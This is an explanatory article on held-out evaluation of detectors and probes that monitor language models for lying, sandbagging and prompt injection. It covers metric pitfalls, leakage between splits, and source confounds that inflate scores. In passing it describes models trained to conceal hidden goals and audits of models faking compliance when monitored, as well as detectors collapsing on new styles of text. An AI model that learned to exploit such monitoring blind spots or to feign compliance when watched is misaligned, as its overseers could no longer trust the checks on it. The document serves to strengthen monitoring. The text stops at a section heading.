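# Held-out evaluation of detectors of language model behaviour: leakage, tuning on the test data, missing positives and confidence intervals

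## What a detector's score is meant to measure

A behavioural detector is a classifier that takes a language model's input or output, or the numbers the model computes internally while processing them, and judges whether a given behaviour is present. The behaviour may be lying, deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging), sabotaging a coding task, or obeying an instruction that a stranger planted in an email. Developers use detectors to screen the traffic of deployed models and to watch agents, which are models that act through tools such as a mail client or a command line. Researchers use them to count how often a model misbehaves. Held-out evaluation measures a detector on examples that played no part in building it. The reported result is usually a single number, most often an F1 score or an AUROC, and how informative it is depends on the examples used.

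### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are text classifiers, which see only the text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them, all built to catch prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Each classifier sits between the agent and its tools and drops any tool output it flags. All but one have fewer than 600 million parameters, so they need little compute, and none requires changing the agent's model.

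A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reduces the model's activations (its internal numbers) to one score. In the simplest version described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages the sums over the text. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. A probe can also, in principle, detect information that is not in the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that detectors can be tested on it. Both denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them was lying. A probe told the two apart almost perfectly, although their transcripts had the same structure.

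The third kind is a language model used as a judge, which answers a written question about the text. Liu gave a general-purpose model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Other judges return only a verdict, without a score.

### What the reader of a score wants to know

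An F1 of 0.95 in an abstract measures how well a detector did on one set of examples. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the detector wants to know how well it will do on replies, emails and tool outputs that nobody has seen or labelled yet.

Performance on the two can differ enormously. PIGuard, a detector in Liu's comparison, caught 95.1% of the injected texts in BIPIA, a public benchmark of emails, tables and coding questions, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless texts. On AgentDojo, which simulates an agent working in banking, travel and office software, it caught 2.1% at the same rate of false alarms. Probes show similar drops. A linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks missed 13.7% of short attack prompts and 99.1% of attacks within very long prompts, which were absent from its training data. *Pressure-Testing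 Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes were close to perfect on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed, unless the training data had included varied styles.

So a score depends on the detector, the examples it is tested on, and a few choices about how to count. These choices are easiest to see in a worked example.

### Counting hits and misses

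Suppose a lie detector reads 1,000 replies from a language model, 100 of which are lies. Each lie is a positive, an example that shows the target behaviour, and each honest reply is a negative. The following table, known as a confusion matrix, shows the counts that *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses to compare 22 metrics.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
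|---|---|---|---|
| Positives (lies) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Negatives (honest replies) | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Write TP, FN, FP and TN for the four inner cells. The usual measures follow directly:

- Prevalence, the share of positives in the set: 100/1,000 = 0.10.
- Recall, the share of positives that the detector flags: TP/(TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.800.
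- Precision, the share of flagged examples that are positive: TP/(TP + FP) = 80/170 = 0.471.
- False positive rate, the share of negatives that the detector flags: FP/(FP + TN) = 90/900 = 0.100.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 160/270 = 0.593.

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. A detector with perfect recall and a precision of 0.01 has an F1 of about 0.02, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.505. F1 is undefined (zero divided by zero) if a set has no positives and the detector flags nothing. All five figures would also shift a little with another sample of 1,000 replies, so a careful report includes confidence intervals.

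Most detectors produce a graded score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an example is flagged. F1 depends heavily on this threshold. In another constructed case, with 10% positives, Baygin and colleagues applied several thresholds to the same list of detector scores. A threshold of 0.280 gave a recall of 0.950 and an F1 of 0.515. Raising the threshold to 0.568 lowered recall to 0.780 but increased F1 to 0.738.

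AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all positive-negative pairs (90,000 in the lie-detector example) in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting one half. This is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Computing AUROC requires the scores themselves, not just a confusion matrix. AUROC also does not change with prevalence. When Baygin and colleagues repeated every negative in a balanced set 99 times, so that positives made up 1% of the set, AUROC stayed at 0.866, but the average precision along the ranking fell from 0.884 to 0.354. AUROC is therefore of little use to a team that has to run the detector at a particular threshold on traffic where positives are rare.

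### Training, validation and test splits

The builder fits the detector's weights on the training split and chooses its settings, including the threshold, on the validation split. Only the test split, which the builder uses after fixing everything else, can stand in for text the detector will see in the future.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the probe with the lowest error on the validation data, set its threshold on the same data, and then measured it on the test data. No prompt appeared in more than one split. The ordinary user traffic in the training split came from one Google product, the traffic in the validation and test splits came from another, and only the test split included coding questions. This goes some way towards a held-out corpus, which is a test set that shares neither rows nor sources with the data used for fitting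 and choosing. Kramár and colleagues could see the failure on long prompts only because their test split contained a kind of text that the other two lacked.

### What F1 leaves out

The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. Removing all 810 of them from the lie-detector example leaves F1 at 0.593 but raises the false positive rate from 10% to 100%. Baygin and colleagues make the same point with an example of 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, where F1 is 0.900 whether there are zero or 10,000 true negatives.

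As Powers (2015) recounts in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, the F-measure comes from information retrieval, where the negatives are the documents irrelevant to a search. It leaves out true negatives because there are too many to count and users don't care how many the engine passed over. Negatives matter for a monitor, because each harmless text it checks could cause a false alarm, and false alarms add up within a task. ProtectAI v2, another of the detectors that Liu tested, flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo. Since a task usually involves several outputs and one flag is enough to stop it, the detector would have blocked 69.1% of harmless tasks.

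It would be a mistake to conclude that the number of negatives has no effect on F1. Adding negatives that the detector happens to get right changes nothing. Adding negatives of the usual sort brings in false alarms at the usual rate, and these do count. Let p be prevalence, r recall and f the false positive rate. Dividing the four counts by the size of the set and substituting gives

F1 = 2rp / (rp + p + f(1 − p)).

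With r fixed at 0.8 and f at 0.1, the lie detector produces the following on 1,000 replies:

| Positives | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 100 | 50 | 0.889 | 0.842 |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 20 | 90 | 0.471 | 0.593 |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 2 | 99 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

When one example in a thousand is positive, F1 falls to 0.016. The detector distinguishes lies from honest replies equally well in every row, and only the proportion of lies changes. Benchmarks are often balanced or rich in positives, but in use harmless text far outnumbers harmful text, as Liu notes of injected tool outputs. An F1 score from such a benchmark therefore doesn't predict F1 in use, even if recall and false positive rate stay exactly the same.

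Prevalence can also change which of two detectors scores higher. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which violate a safety policy. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.15; judge B has 0.57 and 0.08. From their counts, F1 is 0.45 for A and 0.47 for B. If half the responses were violations, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.80 for A and 0.69 for B. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. It does not depend on prevalence, and is 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B. Their reason is specific to using judges to compare models. If one model misbehaves more often than another, the difference a judge measures is the true difference multiplied by r − f, the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. This factor is 0.61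 for A and 0.49 for B. The choice is less clear for a team that must read every flagged response, since A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms.

### The score of a detector that flags everything

Because F1 depends on the mix, it has no fixed zero point. Consider a detector that flags every example without looking at it. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence p, so

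F1 = 2 · p · 1 / (p + 1) = 2p/(1 + p).

This comes to 0.18 when 10% of the examples are positive and 0.67 when 50% are. The lie detector's 0.593 at 10% positives is therefore respectable, but the same score on a balanced set would be lower than the 0.67 achievable without a detector.

On average, no other detector that ignores its input gets a higher F1 than one that flags everything. In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) consider a detector that flags a random share θ of the examples. Its expected recall is θ and its expected precision is still p, so its expected F1 is 2pθ/(p + θ). This increases with θ, so the best choice is to flag everything (θ = 1). In *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved that, on a randomly shuffled test set, no classifier that ignores its input has a higher expected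 score. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that if a classifier gives every example the same score, choosing the threshold with the best expected F1 means flagging all of them. Tuning a worthless detector for F1 therefore makes it flag everything, which gives a high F1 when most of the test examples are positive. Powers described a similar case in programs that label words by part of speech, where always calling "water" a noun was right about 90% of the time, with perfect recall.

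The flag-everything baseline can be very high on real benchmarks. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) scored their own detector, Gate, on 12,111 examples pooled from 16 public benchmarks of prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of its safety training). Several of those benchmarks consist entirely of attacks. Flagging everything in the pooled set gives an F1 of 0.844, and solving 2p/(1 + p) = 0.844 gives a prevalence p of about 73%. At that prevalence, the lie detector from the table, with recall r = 0.8 and false positive rate f = 0.1, would score 0.87, barely above the baseline. Setting the two F1 formulas equal shows that flagging everything scores higher than a detector once prevalence exceeds (r − f)/(1 − f), which is 78% for the lie detector.

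Gate's headline result is an F1 of 97.4%, with a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 1.0%. Only the improvement over the baseline F1 of 84.4% can be credited to the detector, and readers can calculate it because Goehausen and Sousa report that baseline. If the recall and false positive rate held on other text, F1 would be about 93% with 10% positives and 65% with 1% positives.

### Unverifiable scores

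Van de Bijl and colleagues ask what it means for a model to achieve an F1 of 0.8. It means very little without the prevalence, because flagging everything scores 0.8 on any set that is two-thirds positive. A reader who sees only the F1 can't tell a good detector from one that flags every input.

A score of this sort is unverifiable because a detector that works on new examples and one that does not would be about equally likely to get it. Seeing the score should therefore barely change a reader's estimate of whether the detector works. Prevalence does not make the 97.4% on the pooled benchmarks unverifiable, since a detector could not reach that score there by flagging everything. This does not rule out other explanations for the score, such as test examples that resemble the training examples too closely.

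*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that takes 8,192 activations as input and has 100 labelled examples to learn from. Because the probe has far more weights than examples, it can fit almost any labels perfectly, including labels assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on those 100 examples would therefore be possible whether or not the activations carried a real signal. For this reason, the study counts accuracy only on examples left out of the fitting. It also repeats the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels, to measure how well the probe does when there is nothing to learn, and requires the real accuracy to beat those results.

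A score is false if it differs from what the detector would achieve on new examples, so an unverifiable score may still be accurate. Suppose two teams each report an F1 of 0.98, measured on their own training data. On new replies with the same share of lies, the first detector scores 0.97 and the second 0.30. The first team's reported score was nearly right, but at publication neither readers nor the teams themselves could have known which score was accurate. The scores were unverifiable because results on training data don't show how well a detector works on new text. Measuring each detector again on text that wasn't used to build it would provide the missing evidence.

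## Scores on the training data and on near-copies of it

The case against a score measured on training data, such as the two F1 scores of 0.98 just described, is an argument with a premise that can fail:

1. The detector is flexible enough to fit its training labels, whatever those labels are.
2. It will therefore score highly on its training examples whether or not it has learned to recognise the target behaviour.
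3. A result supports one hypothesis over another only if the result is more probable under the first.
4. So a high training score does not support the claim that the detector has learned the behaviour.

Suppose a reader thinks a detector is as likely to work as not. If a working detector would score 0.98 on its training data 99% of the time, and a useless one 97% of the time, seeing that score raises the reader's confidence that the detector works from 50% to 50.5%. The size of this change depends on how often a useless detector would reach that score, and therefore on whether it can fit arbitrary labels.

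### Fitting labels that mean nothing

A nearest-neighbour classifier can get a perfect score on its training data even when there is nothing to learn. It stores every training example with its label, and gives each new example the label of the closest stored one. If we label 200 different replies from a language model "lie" or "honest" by tossing a coin, then train and test the classifier on those same replies, the closest stored example to each reply is the reply itself, at distance zero. Every answer is therefore right, and F1 is 1. On 200 new replies with coin-toss labels, the classifier is right about half the time and its F1 is about 0.5.

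Even a linear probe, which can only draw a flat boundary between positives and negatives, can generally fit any labelling of its training data if it has enough dimensions. In a plane, a straight line can produce all eight labellings of three points, provided that the points don't lie on one line. This isn't possible for four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. Each further dimension allows one more point, so in d dimensions a flat boundary can generally produce every labelling of d + 1 points.

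Now take 300 labelled replies and a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a common size. Write xᵢ for the activations of reply i, and let yᵢ be +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. The probe needs weights w such that

w · xᵢ = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 300.

These are 300 equations in 4,096 unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of labels unless the activations of one reply are an exact weighted sum of the others', which almost never happens with distinct texts. The sign of w · x then reproduces all 300 labels. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* could therefore have fitted labels assigned by coin toss. A counting result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that even with 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary through the origin can produce half of all possible labellings.

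Most builders penalise large weights, which may keep a probe from fitting the training labels exactly, depending on the activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on correct answers with copies fine-tuned on wrong ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations at some layers varied almost entirely along a single direction. Fitting random labels there would take very large weights on the remaining directions, so a penalised probe might fail to do it. A builder can test whether a probe fits random labels by shuffling the labels, refitting, and checking the training score. If the score is still high, a high training score with the real labels is no evidence that the probe works.

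### Detectors that cannot fit any labels

The argument does not apply to a rule that someone wrote before seeing the data. Suppose a team decides to flag replies containing "I can't recall" as evasive, and then finds that this rule has an F1 of 0.9 on 500 labelled replies. The rule did not depend on those replies, so they are a test set even if the file is named "train". This does not hold if the author read the replies before writing the rule, rewrote it after looking at the misses, or tried several rules and reported the best.

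*PRISM* (2026) audited claims that open models fake compliance when monitored. It wrote down a decision rule for every experiment before running it, but changed two of the rules after the data came in. One was a filter for incoherent text, and a control experiment failed under the original version. The study discloses both changes and releases the results under both filters, so readers can see how much the results depended on changing the filter.

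The argument also doesn't always apply to a detector with very few settings. For example, a detector might flag every reply longer than some number of words, with the cut-off fitted to 100 labelled replies of different lengths. The cut-off can fall in 101 places relative to the replies, so the detector can produce only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible labellings. It would almost never perfectly fit labels assigned by coin toss. A near-perfect training score would therefore be good evidence that length predicts the behaviour in replies of this kind.

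Such a score is still slightly optimistic, and for accuracy there is a simple limit on how optimistic. If the builder chooses among M detectors fixed in advance, using n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(some detector's training accuracy is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2M · exp(−2nε²).

With 100 candidate cut-offs and 1,000 examples, the right-hand side is below 5% at ε = 0.065. If the training accuracy is 95%, the true accuracy is then very unlikely to be below 88%.

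A detector can overfit even if it has few parameters. One that flags x whenever sin(ωx) is positive has a single parameter, ω, but with a suitable value it can produce any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Choosing the input is also a form of fitting, and the parameter count does not include it. If a builder searches 4,096 activations for the one that best matches 12 labels, and every activation is a coin toss, then on average one will match all 12, since 4,096 = 2¹². A detector using only that activation would predict new labels no better than chance.

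A language model used as a judge is a harder case because it has billions of parameters, but its user changes none of them. If the prompt is written in advance, the judge resembles the fixed rule, except that its pretraining data may already include the examples. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that widely used prompt-injection datasets are in the pretraining data of modern models. If the author reads the judge's errors and revises the prompt, the prompt is then fitted to the examples.

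How closely a prompt can fit the examples used to revise it depends on the revisions. Choosing between five general wordings fits the prompt to them only slightly. Adding a clause such as "a promise to call back later is not a lie" because the judge got one reply wrong fits the prompt to that reply. Quoting twenty of the examples with their labels lets the judge look up the answers, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. After enough revisions like these, the judge's score on the examples is a training score, even though nobody trained a model.

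### Leakage between splits

A separate test split solves the problem only if it is truly separate from the training data. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 papers that had found leakage in their own fields, affecting a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes a review of computer security research that found pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers.

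These counts do not give the share of all papers with leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported errors. They call their total a lower bound, since most of the reviews checked only the papers' text, not their code. The errors could be large enough to change conclusions. In civil war prediction, complex models appeared to beat decades-old logistic regression by a wide margin, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

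Their taxonomy has eight types. The right-hand column shows how each could arise with a lie detector.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The builder reports F1 on the training replies |
| Preprocessing on training and test data together | The builder duplicates the rare lies to balance the classes, then splits |
| Feature selection on both | The builder uses all the replies to pick the most predictive layer |
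| Duplicates | The same reply is in both splits |
| Illegitimate features | The input includes the instruction that told the model to lie |
| Temporal leakage | The builder claims to detect future lies but tests on replies older than the training data |
| Dependence between training and test examples | Turns of one conversation are in both splits |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The test set leaves out half-truths |

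The taxonomy is broader than the usual meaning of leakage. For example, leaving out half-truths makes a test too easy but gives the detector no information about the test examples. Illegitimate features include any that identify which dataset an example came from, and these need separate treatment.

Duplicating examples before splitting the data is a particular danger for behavioural detectors, because positives are often scarce. Suppose 10% of the replies are lies, and the builder includes each lie nine times to balance the classes. With a random 80/20 split, the chance that a lie in the test set has none of its eight other copies in the training set is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million.

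### How far copies can raise F1

Let c be the share of test examples that have a copy in the training data, the same for positives and negatives, and suppose that the detector reproduces the right label for each copy. On the remaining examples it has recall r and false positive rate f. The measured rates are then

recall = c + (1 − c)r

false positive rate = (1 − c)f.

Putting these into the formula for F1 gives the following table for a test set with 10% positives. The "working detector" is the lie detector used earlier, with r = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The "useless detector" is a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random labels, 10% of them positive, so r and f are both 0.1 on fresh examples.

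| Test examples with a copy in training | F1 of working detector | F1 of useless detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The test separates the two detectors easily when it contains no copies of training examples, but barely separates them when 90% of it is copies. At 90%, an F1 above 0.9 is as unverifiable as one measured on the training data.

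Copies add c(1 − r) to measured recall, so the same amount of copying inflates the score more when the true recall is low. If 30% of the positives have copies, a detector with a true recall of 0.5 gains 15 points, but one with a true recall of 0.95 gains only 1.5.

### Measured effects

One of the largest measured effects comes from *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), in which Kirin corrects his own earlier result. He trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred. The first version tested the probe on rows derived from its own training pairs and reported an accuracy of 84.5%. With every pair confined to one split, accuracy is 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%. An intermediate correction had given 56.5%, but it cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ.

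Near-copies split between the training and test data can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe for conflicts between a passage and what the model has memorised. The examples come in nearly identical pairs, one with a conflict and one without. If a random split puts one member of a pair in training and the other in test, the test example's closest match in the training data has the opposite label. Accuracy was 24.4% with a random split and 56% with the pairs kept together.

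Kirin's first version included a similar result. A probe that judged each reply by itself was right only 21.75% of the time, which Kirin took as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. The corrected accuracy is 54.9%, and Kirin has withdrawn the claim. An accuracy far below chance is therefore a reason to check the split before looking for an explanation in the model.

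Bookkeeping errors can cause smaller leaks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) initially reported an accuracy of 0.669 for probes that choose the best of several candidate answers. The data was split by item IDs built from row numbers, which repeated across subjects, so 195 items ended up on both sides of the split. Without those items accuracy is 0.627, although a change in how ties are counted could explain 0.006 to 0.008 of the difference.

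Other studies found overlap between training and test data but almost no effect on scores. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for several types of error, using many variants of each base problem. Keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. *PRISM* examined a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025 to detect when a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested. The released code for splitting the data included a reasoning trace twice if it was positive on two annotation keys, so 194 of the 685 test positives also appeared word for word in the training set. For 676 of the 1,370 test examples, the training set also contained the other version of the same prompt ("real" or "hypothetical").

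The audit trained a classifier on word counts instead of retraining the probe. This classifier reached 96.5% accuracy on the leaky split and 96.0% after the audit removed the duplicates and kept the partners together, so the overlap does not explain its high accuracy. The overlap could still have inflated the probe's reported 95.1%, since a probe with thousands of inputs can memorise more.

Scores in both studies were near the ceiling, so copies could raise them only slightly. A small gap between the two kinds of split shows that the score does not come from copies, but not that the detector can handle new wording. When Zolfaghari grouped examples by question, AUROC fell by less than 0.007 in most models and by at most 0.019 in any model. On reworded versions of the questions, it fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59.

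### Preprocessing fitted on all rows

Information can also leak between splits that share no examples. Before training a probe, researchers sometimes subtract the average activations of each class to remove a difference they are not interested in. If they compute these averages over the whole dataset, the average subtracted from each test example is partly based on that example.

*PRISM* works out the consequence for activations that contain no information about the label. After the subtraction, the activations in each class add up to zero. If each class has n examples, t of them are held out for testing, and the held-out examples of one class add up to S, then the remaining training examples of that class add up to −S and their average is −S/(n − t). The training average therefore lies on the opposite side of zero from the average of the test examples in the same class. A probe that assigns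 each example to the class with the nearer training average tends to choose the wrong class.

The resulting AUROC is approximately

Φ(−(1 − t/n) · √(2d / (2 + (2t − 1)(1 − t/n)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 100 examples per class, five folds (so t = 20) and d = 50, this comes to about 0.08, although the true value is 0.5.

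The error can go the other way with a more flexible probe. The audit included a control in which AUROC should have been 0.5 after the subtraction, but a small neural network scored 0.63 on one model and 0.78 on another. The remedy, which needs no extra data, is to compute every average, scale and projection from the training fold only and apply them unchanged to the test fold.

### Splitting by group

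To keep related examples together, a builder first lists the keys that could connect them: the conversation, scenario, template, source document and pair. The right key depends on what the detector should generalise to. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, uses a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A random split of the questions repeats no row exactly but puts the same people on both sides, so the study bases its main results on folds that keep all questions about a person together. The builder also needs to check that keys are unique, since IDs can repeat, as they do in Kirin.

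Keys recorded in the data will miss near-copies that arrived by different routes, so the next step is to search the text itself. One common way to compare two texts is to break each into overlapping runs of five characters, called shingles, and compute the Jaccard similarity:

J = shingles in both texts / shingles in either text.

"Send the report to anna" and "send the report to boris" have 19 and 20 shingles and share 15, so J = 15/24 = 0.625. In an email of 1,000 characters, the same change of name would leave J at about 0.98. A scenario with changed names is therefore easy to find when the text is long and the names appear rarely, but harder to find when the text is short.

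Comparing every pair is slow, because the 12,111 examples in the Gate evaluation form 73 million pairs. MinHash avoids most of this work by replacing each text with a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns a random-looking number to every possible shingle, and the method keeps only the smallest number found in each text. Across two texts, the smallest number belongs to a random member of their combined shingles. The two texts have the same smallest number exactly when that shingle occurs in both, so the probability of a match is J. The fraction of matches over, say, 128 hash functions therefore estimates J without a direct comparison of the texts.

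A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, finds the pairs worth checking. It divides the list of numbers into b bands of k numbers, and selects any two texts that agree on an entire band. The chance of selecting a pair is

1 − (1 − Jᵏ)ᵇ.

With 16 bands of 8 numbers this is 95% at J = 0.8, 6% at J = 0.5 and 1% at J = 0.4.

The groups found in these ways overlap, so the builder has to merge them. If replies A and B come from one conversation, and B is a near-copy of C from another conversation, all three belong together, even if A and C have no words in common. The usual algorithm, union-find, starts with every example in its own group and merges two groups whenever a key or a near-copy links them. The largest group is worth checking afterwards, because a standard greeting or disclaimer can link thousands of otherwise unrelated examples, which makes it impossible to form balanced folds.

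Finally, the builder assigns whole groups to folds, keeping the share of positives as even as possible across folds. In an earlier version of their Gate evaluation, Goehausen and Sousa used a method that did not balance the positives. The difference between grouped and ungrouped folds reflected uneven shares of positives as well as leakage, so they replaced that method.

### Grouped and ungrouped folds in the Gate evaluation

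Goehausen and Sousa work for Constellation Network, the company that makes Gate. Their evaluation includes a direct test for leakage. It splits the examples into five folds twice, once at random by row and once by group, and trains and tests the same type of classifier both ways. A group consists of all the pieces of one original prompt, merged with near-copies at a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.8 or more. The quantity of interest is

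ΔF1 = F1 with folds by row − F1 with folds by group.

A large positive gap would mean that the detector does better when near-copies of the test examples are in its training data.

Goehausen and Sousa say that the comparison is uninformative if no prompt is long enough to need dividing and the search finds no near-copies. Every example is then its own group, so the grouped folds are just another random split and a gap near zero shows nothing. In the published data, every prompt fits in one piece, so only the near-copy search can have formed any groups.

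The headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the folds split by row. The text of the evaluation omits the gap between this score and the grouped F1, as well as the number of groups the search found, so a reader can't tell whether the grouped F1 would be 97% or several points lower. Goehausen and Sousa describe the grouped folds as a diagnostic and "not a guarantee", and note that heavy paraphrase, translation or re-encoding would escape the search.

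### What a shuffled-label check can detect

The Gate evaluation also reports a check with shuffled labels, but two accounts of it differ. According to Goehausen and Sousa, they compared the detector's existing predictions with shuffled labels. Any detector, leaky or not, would score at chance on that comparison, because shuffled labels have no connection with its predictions. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) instead describes retraining the final classifier on the shuffled labels, which does test for leakage.

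The published numbers fit the company's account better. At its headline threshold, Gate flags about 70% of the examples, so comparing its existing predictions with shuffled labels should give an F1 of about 0.72. The reported F1 is 0.844, exactly what a detector gets by flagging everything, as a classifier retrained on meaningless labels and tuned for F1 should do.

The shuffled-label check misses leakage through near-copies, even when the probe is retrained. *The Model's Tell* (2026) applied the check to probes that detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. AUROC with shuffled labels was between 0.50 and 0.52 on every test set for three models, and the paper concludes that its probes had not memorised specific samples. But shuffling row by row gives two copies of the same text unrelated labels, so a probe that memorised the training copy would still score at chance on the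 test copy. With the real labels, memorising the training copy would raise its score. To detect this leakage, a builder can give all the texts in a group of near-copies the same random label, retrain, and test on folds split by row. Any score clearly above chance then comes from the copies.

### Zero exact overlap in KinyaMed

A medical example shows that a simple overlap check can fail completely. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) set out to build a classifier that sorts messages from patients in Rwanda into critical, urgent and routine. A program generated the first corpus of one million rows by wrapping 184 short symptom phrases in different greetings, times and closing lines. The label depended only on the phrase. In a later version of the corpus, one phrase about fever with a rash produced 446 rows, all labelled urgent.

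For one split of the first corpus, Bayizere held out whole "families" of phrases. The split's record correctly listed zero rows with identical text in training and test, and zero families in both. But it also showed that all 114,321 test rows used a phrase that occurred in the training data, because holding out a family did not hold out all its phrases. A classifier could therefore have memorised each phrase's label and ignored everything else. Bayizere had computed this 100% overlap when he first created the split, but overlooked it because people read only the two fields that were zero. He does not report how much the leak raised any score.

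Overlap also depends on which training set is paired with which test set. Bayizere had also split the same corpus by phrase, and that split was clean when its own training and test sets were compared. But 101,945 of the 114,321 rows in the family test set, or 89%, appeared word for word in the phrase split's training data. A model trained on the phrase split and tested on the family test set would have been tested mostly on rows from its own training data.

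Text similarity missed near-copies in the second corpus. Most symptoms had one phrase for patients describing themselves and another for relatives describing the patient. The two phrases for fever with a rash have a word-level Jaccard similarity of 0.40, below the project's near-copy threshold of 0.85. According to Bayizere's notes, the two phrases were in separate groups for 60 of the 61 symptoms that had both, though no surviving script reproduces the count. A threshold low enough to catch such pairs would also have merged unrelated complaints that share words.

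Bayizere solved this by using the authoring records, which list the phrases that describe each symptom. The splitting program now groups all phrases listed for a symptom, and stops with an error if a listed phrase is not in the corpus, so that a spelling mistake cannot cause the leak again unnoticed. The stricter grouping leaves much less independent test data than the number of rows suggests. One evaluation set has 17,942 rows, but they come from nine distinct sentences in five groups, so confidence intervals have to be computed by resampling groups instead of rows.

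## When the source of an example gives away its label

A test set can be too easy even if it shares no sentence, template or conversation with the training data. Its positives and negatives usually come from different sources. For example, builders take attacks from a published collection and harmless text from an email archive or a set of everyday questions. Any feature that separates the collections, such as layout or length, then also predicts the label. A detector can score close to 1 by telling the collections apart, without having learned anything about the target behaviour.

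### A worked case with two datasets

Suppose a team building a lie detector collects 500 lies from roleplay dialogues, all longer than 100 words, and 500 honest answers to quiz questions, all shorter than 20. A detector that flags every reply of more than 50 words classifies all 1,000 correctly. A random 80/20 split does not expose the problem, because the lies in the test set are also longer than the honest answers. F1 and AUROC are both 1 there too. A search for near-copies finds nothing, and keeping each conversation in one split doesn't change the scores.

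The team then tests the detector on three new sources, each with 100 lies and 100 honest replies. They compute AUROC using reply length as the detector's score.

| New source | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay, all replies long | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Quiz, all replies short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interviews, with short lies and long honest replies | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

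In the interviews, people lie with short denials and give long explanations when they are honest. Longer answers tended to be lies in the training data, so the detector ranks the honest answer in every pair as more likely to be a lie. This can produce an AUROC far below 0.5 on a new dataset.

A detector can score well by recognising the source even when the sources only partly separate the classes. If 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest replies in a balanced pool come from source A, and the rest come from source B, a detector that recognises only the source has an F1 and an AUROC of 0.90.

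The same calculation works for a pool of many datasets. Let dataset i hold a share aᵢ of all the positives and bᵢ of all the negatives, and suppose that a detector gives every example the proportion of positives in its dataset. If no two mixed datasets have the same proportion, then

AUROC = Σ aᵢbⱼ + ½ Σ aᵢbᵢ,

where the first sum runs over pairs of datasets in which i has the higher proportion of positives. The second sum covers pairs from the same dataset, which this detector can't tell apart.

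Leave-one-dataset-out testing makes the shortcut much less useful. The builder trains the detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The detector cannot learn in training which label goes with the style of the test data, unless another dataset has a similar style.

### Eighteen datasets of malicious and harmless prompts

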